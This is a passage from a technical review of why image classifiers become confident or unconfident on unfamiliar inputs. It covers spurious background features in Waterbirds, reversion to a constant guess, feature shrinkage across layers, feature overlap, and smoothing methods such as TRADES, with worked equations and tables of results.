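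Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, prove a more general result. They assume that the input values are independent given the label and that only one of them, $x_1$, separates the classes with a single cut. Let $\gamma$ be the smallest size of $x_1$ in the data, which must be at least 1. For an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, they show that if training converges under certain technical conditions, the output depends on $x_1$ alone. For an input on the positive side of the data, their formula makes the score proportional to

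$$\gamma x_1 + 1.$$

The score does not depend on the other values, even if one of them also determines the class. An input with a large enough $x_1$ would therefore score higher than any training example, even if all its other values were meaningless.

*Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) drops such assumptions about the data and proves that a simplicity bias still arises when the initial weights are small. It does not identify which features the network learns.

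Networks do not always learn the simpler feature. In Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues' experiment with two usable directions, the network learned the complicated banded pattern when the classes were only slightly apart along the simple direction, so a feature's strength matters as well as its simplicity. Shah and colleagues only hypothesise that spurious features in real photographs tend to be the simple ones.

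### How a max-margin classifier comes to use the background

A classifier can learn to use the background even when shape is just as simple and completely reliable. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) explains how this happens in the max-margin classifier, the linear classifier whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training example. Gradient descent on a linear classifier approaches this solution if the classes are separable and training continues long enough.

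Suppose each photograph has a shape value $x_1$, which is positive for cows and negative for camels, and a background value $x_2$, which is 1 for grass and $-1$ for sand. If every cow had $x_1 = 1$ and every camel had $x_1 = -1$, the max-margin classifier would ignore the background, no matter how rare cows on sand were.

Real shapes vary, and a larger group is more likely to contain a hard example. Suppose that among 1,000 cows on grass, the least cow-like has $x_1 = 0.5$, while among 10 cows on sand, the least cow-like has $x_1 = 2$. The camels mirror this, with most of them on sand. A boundary that uses only shape lies at $x_1 = 0$, just 0.5 from the nearest example. The max-margin boundary is instead

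$$0.8x_1 + 0.6x_2 = 0.$$

Because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$, the left-hand side gives the distance from this boundary. The hardest cow on grass is at a distance of $0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.6 = 1$, and the hardest cow on sand is at a distance of $0.8 \times 2 - 0.6 = 1$. Using the background doubles the margin from 0.5 to 1, and every training example is still on the correct side. But a new cow on sand with $x_1 = 0.5$ gets a score of $-0.2$, so the classifier labels it a camel.

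Nagarajan and colleagues call this imbalance a geometric skew. They measure it by the length of the smallest weight vector that uses only shape and gives every example a score of at least 1 for its own class. In the example, this length is 2 for all the photographs but only 0.5 for the minority on unusual backgrounds. If $\rho$ is the ratio of the minority's length to the overall length, here 0.25, an informal version of their Theorem 1 bounds the background weight:

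$$1 - 2\sqrt{\rho} \;\le\; w_{\text{background}} \;\le\; \frac{1}{\rho} - 1.$$

At $\rho = 0.25$ the weight is bounded between 0 and 3, and its actual value is 0.6. At $\rho = 0.01$ the weight must be at least 0.8. Switching the background then lowers a score by at least 1.6, which is enough to misclassify the examples nearest the boundary. At $\rho = 1$ the weight cannot be positive.

The argument holds only if larger groups require longer weight vectors. Nagarajan and colleagues found this pattern in MNIST and CIFAR-10 but did not prove why it holds. They also trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 images with an added line whose colour was correlated with the class. Its accuracy fell by at least 10% when the correlation no longer held.

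### What early training leaves behind

Stopping gradient descent after a finite time can also leave a classifier dependent on the background, even if the max-margin solution ignores it. In the version where every shape value is 1 or $-1$, suppose 90% of the animals are on their usual background. All examples start with the same loss, so the first step raises the shape weight by 1 unit and the background weight by $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$ units.

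Animals on unusual backgrounds then have a higher loss and push the background weight down. With an exponential loss, which behaves like cross-entropy once the examples are well fitted, the two pushes balance when

$$w_{\text{background}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{0.9}{0.1} = 1.10.$$

The shape weight keeps growing, but only with the logarithm of training time (the number of steps multiplied by the step size). It takes about 100,000 units of time to reach ten times the background weight, and almost 6 billion to reach twenty times.

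Nagarajan and colleagues call this a statistical skew. They prove that the background's influence relative to the shape's shrinks only in proportion to $1/\ln t$, where $t$ is training time, and that a stronger correlation makes this relative influence larger at any given time.

They also isolated the effect in neural networks. They made two copies of each image, adding an artificial feature that matched the label in one copy and contradicted it in the other. They then duplicated the matching copies until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates leave the geometry unchanged, but a fully connected network on MNIST and a ResNet on CIFAR-10 both relied more on the artificial feature when trained on the enlarged set.

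### From a familiar background to a confident answer

An empty grassy field has neither a cow's shape nor a camel's, so suppose its shape value is 0. A classifier that used only shape would give it 50% confidence. The two kinds of skew lead to different levels of confidence on the field.

Both classifiers label the empty field "cow", but only the one in the geometric example becomes nearly certain. There, continued training scales up all the weights while keeping their ratio roughly fixed, so the field's logit gap stays at about 0.6 times that of the nearest training examples. When those examples have a gap of 5 (99.3% confidence), the field has a gap of $0.6 \times 5 = 3$ (95.3%). When they reach 10, the field reaches 6 (99.8%). In the statistical example, the background weight settles at 1.10, so confidence on the field settles at 75%, while confidence on the training photographs approaches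 100%.

*Robustness to Spurious Correlations Improves Semantic Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2023) describes the extreme case in which the output depends almost entirely on the background. An unfamiliar object on a familiar background then gets the same output as a training image. A shared background may therefore be one source of the overlap that Pearce and colleagues measured in the final layer.

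Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection*, prove a related result for linear classifiers with Gaussian features. Let $z$ be the value of the background feature, and let $\beta$ be its mean in the positive class divided by its variance. If the classes are equally common and the object itself favours neither, the probability of the positive class is

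$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2\beta z}}.$$

The classifier therefore reaches any confidence below 100% at some value of $z$, but the theorem does not show how common such values are. If the background feature has a mean of 2 and a variance of 1, then $\beta = 2$ and 99% confidence requires $z = 1.15$, which is within one standard deviation of the mean. If the mean is 0.2 and the variance is still 1, 99% confidence requires $z = 11.5$, which is more than 11 standard deviations above the mean.

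### Landscapes without birds

Ming and colleagues use the term "spurious OOD input" for an unfamiliar input that has a spurious feature of the training data but none of the features that define a class. They tested such inputs with Waterbirds, a dataset for classifying birds as waterbirds or landbirds. They varied the proportion of birds shown on their usual background (water or land) from 50% to 90%. The spurious OOD inputs were landscapes of water or land without birds. For comparison, they used images with neither birds nor these backgrounds, including house numbers from the SVHN dataset and scenes from the iSUN dataset.

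They computed each image's energy score, which combines all the logits, and set a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images. The table gives the share of OOD images that the threshold also accepted (FPR95) and the AUROC for the empty landscapes. Each figure is the mean of four runs.

| Birds on their usual background | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty landscapes accepted | 59.9% | 74.2% | 74.4% |
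| House numbers accepted | 15.3% | 25.5% | 43.9% |
| iSUN scenes accepted | 19.7% | 43.2% | 57.4% |
| AUROC for empty landscapes | 88.5% | 81.0% | 79.8% |

Landscape detection got worse on average as the correlation increased, but results varied widely between runs. The share of landscapes accepted had a standard deviation of 12 to 13 points, almost as large as its total increase.

The trend was clearer in a simpler test with the digits 0 and 1 on coloured backgrounds, where the spurious OOD inputs were other digits on the same colours. When colour was unrelated to the digit, the threshold accepted 5.4% of these inputs as in-distribution. When 90% of the training digits had one of their usual colours, it accepted 30.5%, and the AUROC fell from 98.3% to 86.7%.

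Reliance on the background cannot explain all of the Waterbirds results. At a correlation of 50%, the background is useless for predicting the bird, yet 60% of the empty landscapes still passed the threshold. They may resemble the training photographs in ways unrelated to the correlation.

The correlation also raised the acceptance rate more for the iSUN scenes (38 points) than for the landscapes (15 points), possibly because the threshold depends on the familiar images too. A bird on an unusual background gives the classifier conflicting evidence, which may lower the image's score. If so, the threshold must fall to keep accepting 95% of familiar images, and a lower threshold accepts more unfamiliar images of every kind.

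### Wrong labels and high confidence

Ming and colleagues support their explanation with the labels their networks assigned. The bird classifier labelled 93.9% of the water landscapes as waterbirds and 80.7% of the land landscapes as landbirds. They also trained a classifier to recognise grey hair in portraits from the CelebA dataset, where 82.9% of the grey-haired people were men. It labelled 86.5% of bald men as grey-haired. This result is less convincing, because the absence of dark hair might itself count as evidence of grey hair.

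These labels are good evidence that the background influences the network's answer, but weaker evidence that it makes the network confident. A two-class network must give an image of an empty lake one of its two labels, even if that label's probability is only 51%.

The results were less extreme when Ming and colleagues used confidence as the score. With 70% of birds on their usual background, the AUROC for empty landscapes was 79.2%, so the network was less confident about the landscape than about the bird photograph in about four out of five random pairs. For the bald men, the AUROC was 68.2%.

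But a good AUROC does not rule out high confidence on the landscapes. The empty field in the geometric example ranks below every training photograph even when its confidence is 95.3%. Measuring mean confidence on the same landscapes at each level of training correlation would test the explanation more directly.

### Whether removing the reliance helps

If reliance on the background causes these failures, reducing it should make empty landscapes easier to detect. Ming and colleagues tested five training methods intended to make a classifier work equally well across environments, using data in which 70% of the birds appeared on their usual background. The AUROC for detecting empty landscapes was between 81.1% and 82.9% with these methods, compared with 81.0% for ordinary training.

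In theory, a method that looks for a consistent predictor across environments can end up relying on background features. If there are no more environments than background features, and the average backgrounds differ sufficiently between environments, some combination of those features predicts the label equally well in every environment.

Zhang and Ranganath attribute the failure to how Ming and colleagues applied the methods, with the water photographs as one environment and the land photographs as another. With this split, a network can predict well on water but poorly on land. One of the methods makes the network's internal features independent of the background, which can also remove information about the bird when background and bird type are correlated.

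Zhang and Ranganath instead changed the weight of each training example. An example with label $y$ and background $z$ gets the weight

$$\frac{p(y)}{p(y \mid z)}.$$

Suppose there are 1,000 waterbirds and 1,000 landbirds, with 70% of each on the usual background. A waterbird on water gets a weight of $0.5/0.7 = 0.71$, and one on land gets $0.5/0.3 = 1.67$. The 700 waterbirds on water then have a total weight of 500, as do the 300 on land. The same holds for landbirds, so the background no longer predicts the bird.

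At this level of correlation, reweighting raised the AUROC for landscapes without birds from 82.1% to 86.9%, averaged over four runs, with a standard error of about 1.6 points for each figure. The network saw no unfamiliar images during training, so the improvement supports the claim that reliance on the background contributes to the problem. The 86.9% is close to the 88.5% that Ming and colleagues found when the training data had no correlation. The comparison is rough because the experiments differed, but it suggests that reweighting removes much of the harm from the correlation, though not the difficulty that exists even without a correlation.

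Reweighting requires someone to identify the spurious feature in advance, but it does not always require labels for it. On Waterbirds, Zhang and Ranganath got comparable results by using the outer border of each image to represent its background.

Changing what the classifier relies on does not remove the background from its internal features. This affects detectors that measure how far an input's features lie from those of the training classes. In the tests by Ming and colleagues, one such detector accepted only 0.8% of the images with unfamiliar backgrounds but 69.4% of the empty landscapes. For these detectors, Zhang and Ranganath penalized features that reveal the background. This generally improved detection, although the features still contained some information about the background.

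### Whether pretraining or scale weakens the effect

Pretraining a network on a large general dataset before adapting it to a smaller task might reduce its reliance on the background by giving it better features for recognising objects. Both research groups started from a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet for the bird and portrait tasks, but this did not eliminate the problem.

Morwani and colleagues tested how much of a pretrained network's information a new classifier uses. They froze a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and trained a small network on its 2,048 output features. On Waterbirds, three directions in this feature space nearly determined the small network's prediction. They then combined those three components from one image with the rest from another. The small network still predicted the first image's label 91.5% of the time, compared with 91.9% on unmixed images. A second network,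 trained without those three directions, was also accurate, so the first had left useful information unused.

The logits still changed by about 25% when the remaining components came from another image, so those components could affect confidence even though they rarely changed the label. Morwani and colleagues also did not establish whether the three directions represented birds or backgrounds, so their result shows that the new classifier relied on few features but not whether those features were spurious.

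A larger network does not necessarily use more of the available features. Shah and colleagues found that networks of several widths and architectures relied only on the simplest feature, but the datasets were artificial and designed to offer a clear choice. None of these experiments compares pretrained and untrained networks on the same unfamiliar inputs, so they do not isolate the effect of pretraining. The pretrained networks were also image classifiers with at most 50 layers, so the results may not apply to large vision-language models, text classifiers or the reward models that score a language model's answers.

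Pretraining on images of cows against many backgrounds could weaken the spurious correlation between cows and grass. But adapting the network to photographs in which 90% of cows stand on grass would make the background predictive again. How much the adapted network relied on the background would depend on how well its pretrained features already separated cows from camels.

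## Why confidence often falls on unfamiliar inputs, and when it does not

The Waterbirds networks were usually less confident about an empty landscape than about a photograph of a bird, as networks are on many other unfamiliar inputs. Pearce and colleagues collected published tests of how well ordinary softmax confidence separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, and found AUROCs from 75% to 99%. Methods built to measure uncertainty typically added only 1 to 5 points. For example, when networks trained on CIFAR-10 had to distinguish its images from images of house numbers, softmax confidence alone had an AUROC of 90.6%, and an ensemble of networks had 93.3%.

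These results contradict the claim that networks are generally as confident about unfamiliar inputs as about familiar ones. Confidence on unfamiliar inputs could still be high, because AUROC measures only ranking. Even at an AUROC of 88%, if we pair a random familiar image with a random unfamiliar one, the unfamiliar image gets the higher confidence about one time in eight. The tests also exclude images optimised to fool the network.

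### Predictions that approach a constant guess

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang et al.) proposes that as inputs become less familiar, a network's predictions approach the best constant guess, which is the single prediction that would give the lowest average training loss if used for every input. For a classifier trained with cross-entropy, this guess matches the proportion of each class in the training data. With ten equally common classes, it gives each class 10%, the lowest confidence possible.

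The tests covered eight datasets, seven of images and one of Amazon reviews. Some shifts away from the training data were artificial, such as corrupted CIFAR-10 images and blurred faces. Others were natural, such as sketches of ImageNet classes, skin lesions from patients in other countries, and reviews by different customers.

The OOD score measures how unfamiliar a test set is. It comes from a simple classifier trained to tell the test examples from the training examples. For images, this was a linear classifier on the features of a pretrained ResNet-18. The score is the average probability the classifier gives that a test example came from the test set. A score of 0.5 means the classifier cannot tell the two sets apart, and 1 means it always can.

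For classifiers, they measured the distance from the constant guess by the average Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i(x_n)\,\ln\frac{p_i(x_n)}{q_i},$$

where $p_i(x_n)$ is the network's probability for class $i$ on input $x_n$ and $q_i$ is that class's share of the training data. With ten equally common classes, a prediction with 99.9% confidence is at a distance of 2.29 if the other classes share the remainder equally. At 50% confidence the distance is 0.51, and at 10% it is zero.

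The distance generally fell as the OOD score rose, for convolutional networks and a transformer, and for three training losses. One of these losses trains a network to predict a number and its variance. The predicted variance rose on unfamiliar inputs, so the pattern is not just a tendency for all outputs to shrink.

The test sets mostly showed familiar classes in an unfamiliar form, such as a sketch of a dog, rather than objects that belong to none of the classes. The Amazon result is also weaker evidence than the others, because Kang and colleagues kept only the unfamiliar reviews that the network had misclassified. Networks tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this selection could itself have brought the predictions closer to the constant guess.

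A constant guess has low confidence only if no class dominates the training data. If 95% of a medical classifier's training scans were healthy, reverting to the constant guess would make it call an unfamiliar scan healthy with 95% confidence.

The training loss also affects what the network reverts to. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict the reward for each possible answer, which was 1 for the right class, $-4$ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for naming any particular class is $-3.5$, so a network that reverts to these averages abstains. In tests on four datasets, these networks abstained more often as the inputs became less familiar. Ordinary classifiers almost never abstained, because abstaining was never the correct label in their training data.

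### How features shrink from layer to layer

Kang and colleagues explain the fall in confidence through the network's weights and biases. Each layer multiplies its incoming features by a weight matrix and adds a bias, which is the same for every input. After training, the matrix responds strongly to only a few directions, and the features of training images lie mostly along them. The features of an unfamiliar image lie partly in other directions, so the multiplication removes more of them. If each of five layers shortened these features by 40% relative to those of a familiar image, about 8% of their relative length would remain. The biases would then largely determine the output.

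They checked each step on a four-layer network with rotated digits and on a ResNet-20 with noisy CIFAR-10 images. As the rotation or noise increased, a smaller share of the features lay along the directions to which the weights respond most, and the product of weights and features shrank in the later layers. With the features at a late layer set to zero, the biases alone produced an output close to the constant guess. The shrinking also occurred in a ResNet-50 shown sketches of ImageNet classes, and in smaller networks with batch normalisation, layer normalisation or neither.

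The theorem they offer in support is weaker than these measurements. It covers two-class ReLU networks without biases, inputs of length at most 1, and gradient descent with infinitesimal steps. They argue that if such a network is deep and wide enough, each layer's weights end up responding almost entirely to a single direction. If, at any layer, the part of the features along that direction has an average length of at most $\epsilon$ on unfamiliar inputs, the average size of the output is at most about

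$$C_0\left(\epsilon + C_2^{-1/L}\sqrt{\frac{L+1}{L}}\right),$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $C_0$ limits how much all the layers together can stretch an input, and $C_2$ is a constant.

Kang and colleagues only hypothesize that unfamiliar features miss the special direction, and the theorem does not prove it. The bound is also loose. As the number of layers grows, the second term approaches 1, so the bound approaches $C_0$ even if $\epsilon$ is zero. Outputs in such a network already cannot exceed $C_0$ for inputs of length at most 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing extra for very deep networks.

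In a separate result, the value of a bias added to the last layer depends only on the class labels of the training examples nearest the boundary. The bias therefore approximates the constant guess if those examples have about the same class proportions as the whole training set.

The random initial weights that Melamed and colleagues studied could also make a network sensitive to directions absent from the training data. In this idealised analysis, the learned weights grow without limit, so the initial weights become negligible. In ordinary training the weights stay finite, so some of that sensitivity can remain.

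Kang and colleagues report two exceptions, and in both the features grew instead of shrinking. When they altered MNIST digits with an adversarial attack, the predictions moved farther from the constant guess. An attack may do this by pushing the features towards the directions the weights respond to. The other exception was a network that estimates age from photographs. Blurring the photographs moved its predictions closer to the constant guess, but adding isolated noisy pixels raised the predicted ages and moved them farther from it. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to use uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles.

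### Evenly spread classes and the network as a filter

The final layer of a classifier compares the features $z$ with one weight vector $w_i$ for each class. Apart from a usually small bias, the logit is

$$z_i = \|w_i\|\,\|z\|\cos\theta_i,$$

where $\theta_i$ is the angle between the features and the weight vector. If the features shrink to half their length, so does every gap between logits, just as it would at a temperature of 2. Smaller features therefore always lower confidence.

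Turning the features away from the closest class vector does not always lower the confidence. Suppose three classes have the weight vectors $(0,1)$, $(-1,0)$ and $(1,0)$. Features of $(1,0)$ align with the third class's vector and give that class a probability of 66.5%. Turning them 26 degrees to $(0.9,-0.44)$ raises this to 70%, because the third class's logit falls by only 0.1 while the first class's falls by 0.44. If the class vectors were 120 degrees apart, the same turn would lower the confidence from 69% to 64%.

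Pearce and colleagues show that spreading the class vectors evenly minimises an idealised training loss, so ordinary training should favour it. For $K$ classes, every pair of vectors then has a cosine of $-1/(K-1)$. Trained networks came close to this arrangement, although the vectors for related classes, such as dog breeds, were closer together.

In a test of whether the arrangement matters, small networks learned to classify three digits, some with their final weights fixed in various positions and others with those weights trained freely. All the networks reached about 99.5% test accuracy, but only those with evenly spread or freely trained weights had a high AUROC when the unfamiliar images were clothing from Fashion-MNIST.

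With evenly spread class vectors of length 1, and features equally far from every class but the closest, the confidence is

$$\frac{1}{1+(K-1)\exp\!\left[-\|z\|\left(\frac{1}{K-1}+\cos\theta\right)\right]},$$

where $\theta$ is the angle to the closest class vector. Take ten classes and a familiar image with $\|z\| = 10$ and $\cos\theta = 0.9$. Its confidence is 99.96%. Halving the length of the features lowers this to 94.6%, and reducing the cosine to 0.5 instead lowers it to 98.0%. Doing both lowers it to 70.2%.

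Pearce and colleagues describe a deep network as a filter to explain why both quantities tend to be smaller for unfamiliar images. Training favors features that distinguish the training classes and does not favor keeping other information. An unfamiliar image usually contains fewer of the patterns those features respond to, and the patterns it does contain appear in unusual combinations.

One test of this idea used the 9-by-9 black-and-white digits mentioned earlier. A trained network classified about 100 million random patterns. The patterns with the highest confidence for each class were noisy but contained shapes that resembled parts of digits. Another test added convolutional layers to networks trained on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST and used the other dataset as the unfamiliar one. Accuracy soon levelled off, but the AUROC continued to improve, which suggests that deeper networks filter more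 thoroughly.

### Extrapolation and overlap in the final layer

When the filter fails, an unfamiliar image can get high confidence in two ways. Its features may lie farther from the boundary than those of the training images, so the softmax extrapolates to even higher confidence. Or its features may overlap with those of a training class, so the final layer cannot distinguish the image from that class.

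Pearce and colleagues estimated how much each failure contributes. They trained ResNet-18 networks on each of five datasets, using the other four as unfamiliar inputs. They scored each image by entropy, which measures how evenly the softmax spreads its probability over the classes. They also fitted a mixture of Gaussians to the training images' final-layer features and scored each image by the density of its features under that mixture. The density score can detect features that lie beyond the training clusters but not features that fall inside them. The researchers therefore attributed its improvement in AUROC over entropy to extrapolation, and its remaining shortfall from a perfect AUROC to overlap.

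| Training data | AUROC from entropy | Points lost to extrapolation | Points lost to overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.3% | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 88.7% | 9.7 | 1.5 |
| SVHN | 90.9% | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.7% | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.6% | 2.0 | 17.5 |
| Mean | 88.4% | 4.2 | 7.4 |

The published table lists the overlap on CIFAR-10 as 0.7, which appears to be a misprint for 10.7. Subtracting the density score's AUROC of 89.3% from 100% gives 10.7 points, and that value is also consistent with the published mean.

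Overlap was a larger problem than extrapolation on average and for the three sets of colour photographs. Extrapolation was the larger problem for the two simplest datasets, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, so a different choice of datasets could reverse the overall ranking.

The method also assigns some unrelated errors to each cause. The overlap figure is a remainder, so it includes any error in the Gaussian mixture's fit to the training features. The extrapolation figure includes familiar images that deserve low confidence because they are ambiguous.

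In one of their examples, they trained a network on three kinds of clothing, including ankle boots, and then gave it handwritten digits. The network consistently classified the digits as ankle boots with high confidence, and the digits' final-layer features resembled those of real boots. No score computed from those features alone could reliably separate the digits from the boots.

Overlap almost disappeared in networks pretrained on ImageNet. Pearce and colleagues adapted an EfficientNet-B1 to five tasks, including satellite images, flowers and diseased bean leaves, and again used the other four datasets as unfamiliar inputs. The mean AUROC was 99.5% with entropy and 100.0% with density, after rounding. But the datasets differed from those in the first experiment, and a satellite image is easy to tell from a flower, so the improvement may come partly from easier comparisons.

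### Detecting the absence of familiar features

Some detectors flag an object as new when its highest logit is low. Dietterich and Guyer (2022) argue in *The Familiarity Hypothesis* that these detectors work mainly because familiar features are missing, not because the network responds to anything new in the image.

In a network trained on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, about ten final-layer features on average had an activity above 1 for images of those classes, compared with six for images of new classes.

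They then checked whether the missing features described the object or its background. They trained a network on eight object classes and tested it on images of those classes and seven new ones. They identified the features that depended on the object by blurring only the object in images of the known classes. For the new-class image with the lowest top logit, they compared each feature's contribution with its average for known images of the predicted class. Features that respond to the object and count in favour of the class lowered the logit by 6.2, while the other features that depend on the object lowered it by only 1.3.

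This image was the most extreme, but the pattern held across all 857 images of new classes. The features that respond to an object and support the class explained nearly all the variation in the top logit. In the new images with the highest logits, these features were more active than their average for known objects. These results concern logits, but confidence depends on the gaps between logits, so a low top logit does not guarantee low confidence.

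If the hypothesis is right, these detectors should miss a new object that has enough familiar features, however unusual the rest of it is. A network trained on horses but not zebras might respond strongly to a zebra's legs and head. If no feature responds to stripes, the stripes would not lower the horse score. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) identifies the same weakness in detectors that rely on learned features, and proposes adding a separate score for what is new in the image.

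*From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) uses the term "familiarity trap" for cases where a network confidently mistakes a new class for a similar known one. Distance from the training data is therefore a poor guide to confidence. A photograph of an unknown breed of dog is closer to the training images than static is, but it can get higher confidence because it contains more of the features the network uses to recognise dogs. A spurious OOD input, such as a landscape without a bird, can get high confidence for a similar reason.

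### Why scaled inputs behave differently

Confidence can fall on unfamiliar images even though, by the theorem of Hein and colleagues, it grows as an input is scaled up. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying an input by $\alpha$ multiplies its final-layer features by $\alpha$. With biases, this is approximately true once the input is large enough. An unfamiliar image of ordinary brightness has not been scaled up in this way, so the filter can leave its features small.

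The formula for evenly spread classes gives both results. The unfamiliar image in the earlier example had features of length 5 and a cosine of 0.5, which gave a confidence of 70.2%. Doubling every pixel value would double the length of its features and raise the confidence to 98.0%. Quadrupling the pixel values would raise it above 99.99%, although the image would contain no more evidence for the class. In line with this, Hein and colleagues usually had to scale up images of random noise before a network became nearly certain about them.

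Pearce and colleagues add that diagrams with only two inputs are misleading about image classifiers. In two dimensions, moving outwards is the most obvious way to leave the training data, and a network has few patterns to filter. An image, however, can be unfamiliar in many ways without being brighter. Two-dimensional diagrams remain a reasonable guide for inputs with no maximum value, such as the dates in Hoffmann and Klein's study.

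Adversarial examples can enlarge the features without scaling the input. An attacker can keep the brightness within its normal range and choose a change that matches what the network detects. The filter makes such inputs rare among unrelated photographs, but a search can still find them.

### Evidence from larger pretrained models

Most of these measurements come from small or medium-sized networks. The largest that Kang and colleagues tested were a ResNet-50 and DistilBERT, a compressed language model, so their results do not show whether much larger models also revert to a constant guess.

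*Are You Thinking What I am Thinking?* (2026) tested ImageNet models on microscopy images and rangoli, a South Asian form of decorative art, neither of which is an ImageNet class. The models' internal activity varied much more within each of these groups than within familiar classes, and their predictions were spread over many unrelated labels.

That spread has two possible explanations. The models may have reverted to a constant guess, giving all the classes similar probabilities, so that small differences between images decided which class ranked highest. Or they may have assigned different labels to different images with high confidence. The average confidence on these images would help distinguish the two explanations.

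*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) proves a form of reversion for pretrained models that classify rows of a table. Such a model receives a new table's labelled rows together with the row to classify, and its attention layers weight the labelled rows by how they relate to that row. The proof assumes that these weights become nearly equal when the row is very unfamiliar. The weighted average then no longer depends on that row, so all very unfamiliar rows get the same prediction.

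The proof depends mostly on the assumption. Each weight depends exponentially on a product of the unfamiliar row's representation and a labelled row's representation. If the unfamiliar row's representation only grew in length, the weights would become less equal and the proof would not apply. Even when the proof applies, the shared prediction can still be confident, and its accuracy is the proportion of unfamiliar rows that have the predicted label.

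## What smoothing near the training data changes farther away

Several training methods make a classifier smoother near its training examples or between them. They do not train on inputs farther away, so their effect there depends on how the network extrapolates.

### What a limit on the slope allows

Suppose the gap $g$ between two classes' logits has Lipschitz constant $L$. The gap is zero on the decision boundary, so at an input $x$ whose distance from the boundary is $r$,

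$$|g(x)| \le L\,r.$$

A two-class network that is 99% confident at 2 units from the boundary has a gap of 4.6 there, so $L$ must be at least 2.3. The same $L$ allows a gap of 46 at 20 units, which would give the other class a probability of about $10^{-20}$.

Lowering $L$ therefore slows the growth of confidence but does not cap it. To rule out 99% confidence 20 units from the boundary, $L$ must be below 0.23. The gap at 2 units could then be at most 0.46, or 61% confidence, so the network would be unsure about any training example that close.

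The bound is only an upper limit, and a smoother network might still be better at telling familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. *RegMixup* (Pinto, Yang and colleagues, 2022) compared networks with and without spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can stretch its input and so limits $L$. For a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC for detecting house numbers was 95.6% with the limit and 96.0% without it. When the training data was CIFAR-100, the limit raised the AUROC from 79.7% to 83.4% for the same architecture but lowered it from 82.5% to 80.8% for a ResNet-50. Limiting the slope had no consistent benefit, although AUROC would not reveal a drop in confidence that affected all images equally.

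### The TRADES loss

Adversarial training smooths the network only within a ball of radius $r$ around each training example. The standard version minimises the cross-entropy at the worst point in the ball, whereas TRADES, a variant from 2019, separates accuracy from smoothness. For an example $x_i$ with label $y_i$, its loss is

$$\ell(f(x_i), y_i) + \beta \max_{\|x' - x_i\| \le r} D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(f(x'), f(x_i)\bigr),$$

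where $f(x)$ is the list of class probabilities that the network gives to $x$.

The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy on the unchanged example. The second term contains the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}$, between the prediction at the centre of the ball and the prediction at any other point in it. The constant $\beta$ sets the weight of this divergence relative to the cross-entropy.

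Suppose a two-class network gives the correct class a probability of 90% at the centre of the ball and 60% at the worst point. The first term is $-\ln 0.9 = 0.105$ and the divergence is 0.311. If $\beta = 6$, the second term contributes 1.87, so the network can lower its loss much more by making its predictions at the two points more similar than by becoming more confident at the centre.

The second term compares the network's predictions with each other rather than with the label. It is zero if the network assigns the correct class a probability of 70% throughout the ball, whereas standard adversarial training would still push that probability up. Neither loss has a term for inputs outside the balls.

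### Which label an unseen class gets

In *Probing Predictions on OOD Images via Nearest Categories*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) tested whether these losses nevertheless change predictions far from the data. They removed one class from a training set, trained a network on the remaining classes and gave it images of the missing class. For each image, they found the nearest training image, measured by the straight-line distance between pixel values. They counted how often the network gave the new image the same label as its nearest training image.

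The table shows this agreement, averaged over ten choices of missing class for MNIST and three for each of the other datasets. ImgNet100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and the CIFAR-100 networks used that dataset's 20 broad categories as classes.

| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImgNet100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 49% | 24% | 18% | 4% |
| TRADES, radius 2 | 59% | 34% | 29% | 4% |
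| TRADES, radius 4 | 59% | 37% | 29% | 5% |
| TRADES, radius 8 | 52% | 34% | 29% | 6% |
| Standard adversarial, radius 2 | 60% | 36% | 26% | 4% |

Random labels would agree about 11% of the time on MNIST and CIFAR-10, 5% on CIFAR-100 and 1% on ImgNet100. Even ordinary networks agree more often than this. On CIFAR-10, smoothing raised agreement from 24% to between 34% and 37%. On ImgNet100, agreement never exceeded 6%, although the small increases were statistically significant for all three missing classes.

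Yang and colleagues checked whether the unfamiliar images lay inside the smoothed balls, which would make this result unsurprising. They used several attacks to search for the nearest adversarial example to each of 300 correctly classified training images, and took the distance to it as the measured robust radius. In 186 of 190 networks, fewer than 2% of the unfamiliar images lay within the measured robust radius of their nearest training image. The true share may be even lower, because the attacks may have missed closer adversarial examples.

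Smoothing near the training data therefore moved the decision boundary far outside the smoothed region. The effect depends strongly on direction. A network can keep the same label from a training image to a distant image of an unseen class, yet change it after a much shorter step in a direction chosen by an attack. Paiton and colleagues found that the boundary had lower curvature after adversarial training, which may explain the effect, since a flatter boundary may extend farther in a consistent direction. But Yang and colleagues did not test a mechanism, and attribute the effect only to the general tendencies of robust networks.

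They also tested images of familiar classes with corruptions such as blur, noise or snow. TRADES with a radius of 2 raised agreement on all 255 sets of corrupted images, by an average factor of 1.35 on CIFAR-10 and 1.66 on ImgNet100. Because these images belong to familiar classes, the nearest training image can have the correct label. On most of the sets, networks were more accurate on images where their answer matched the nearest training image's label.

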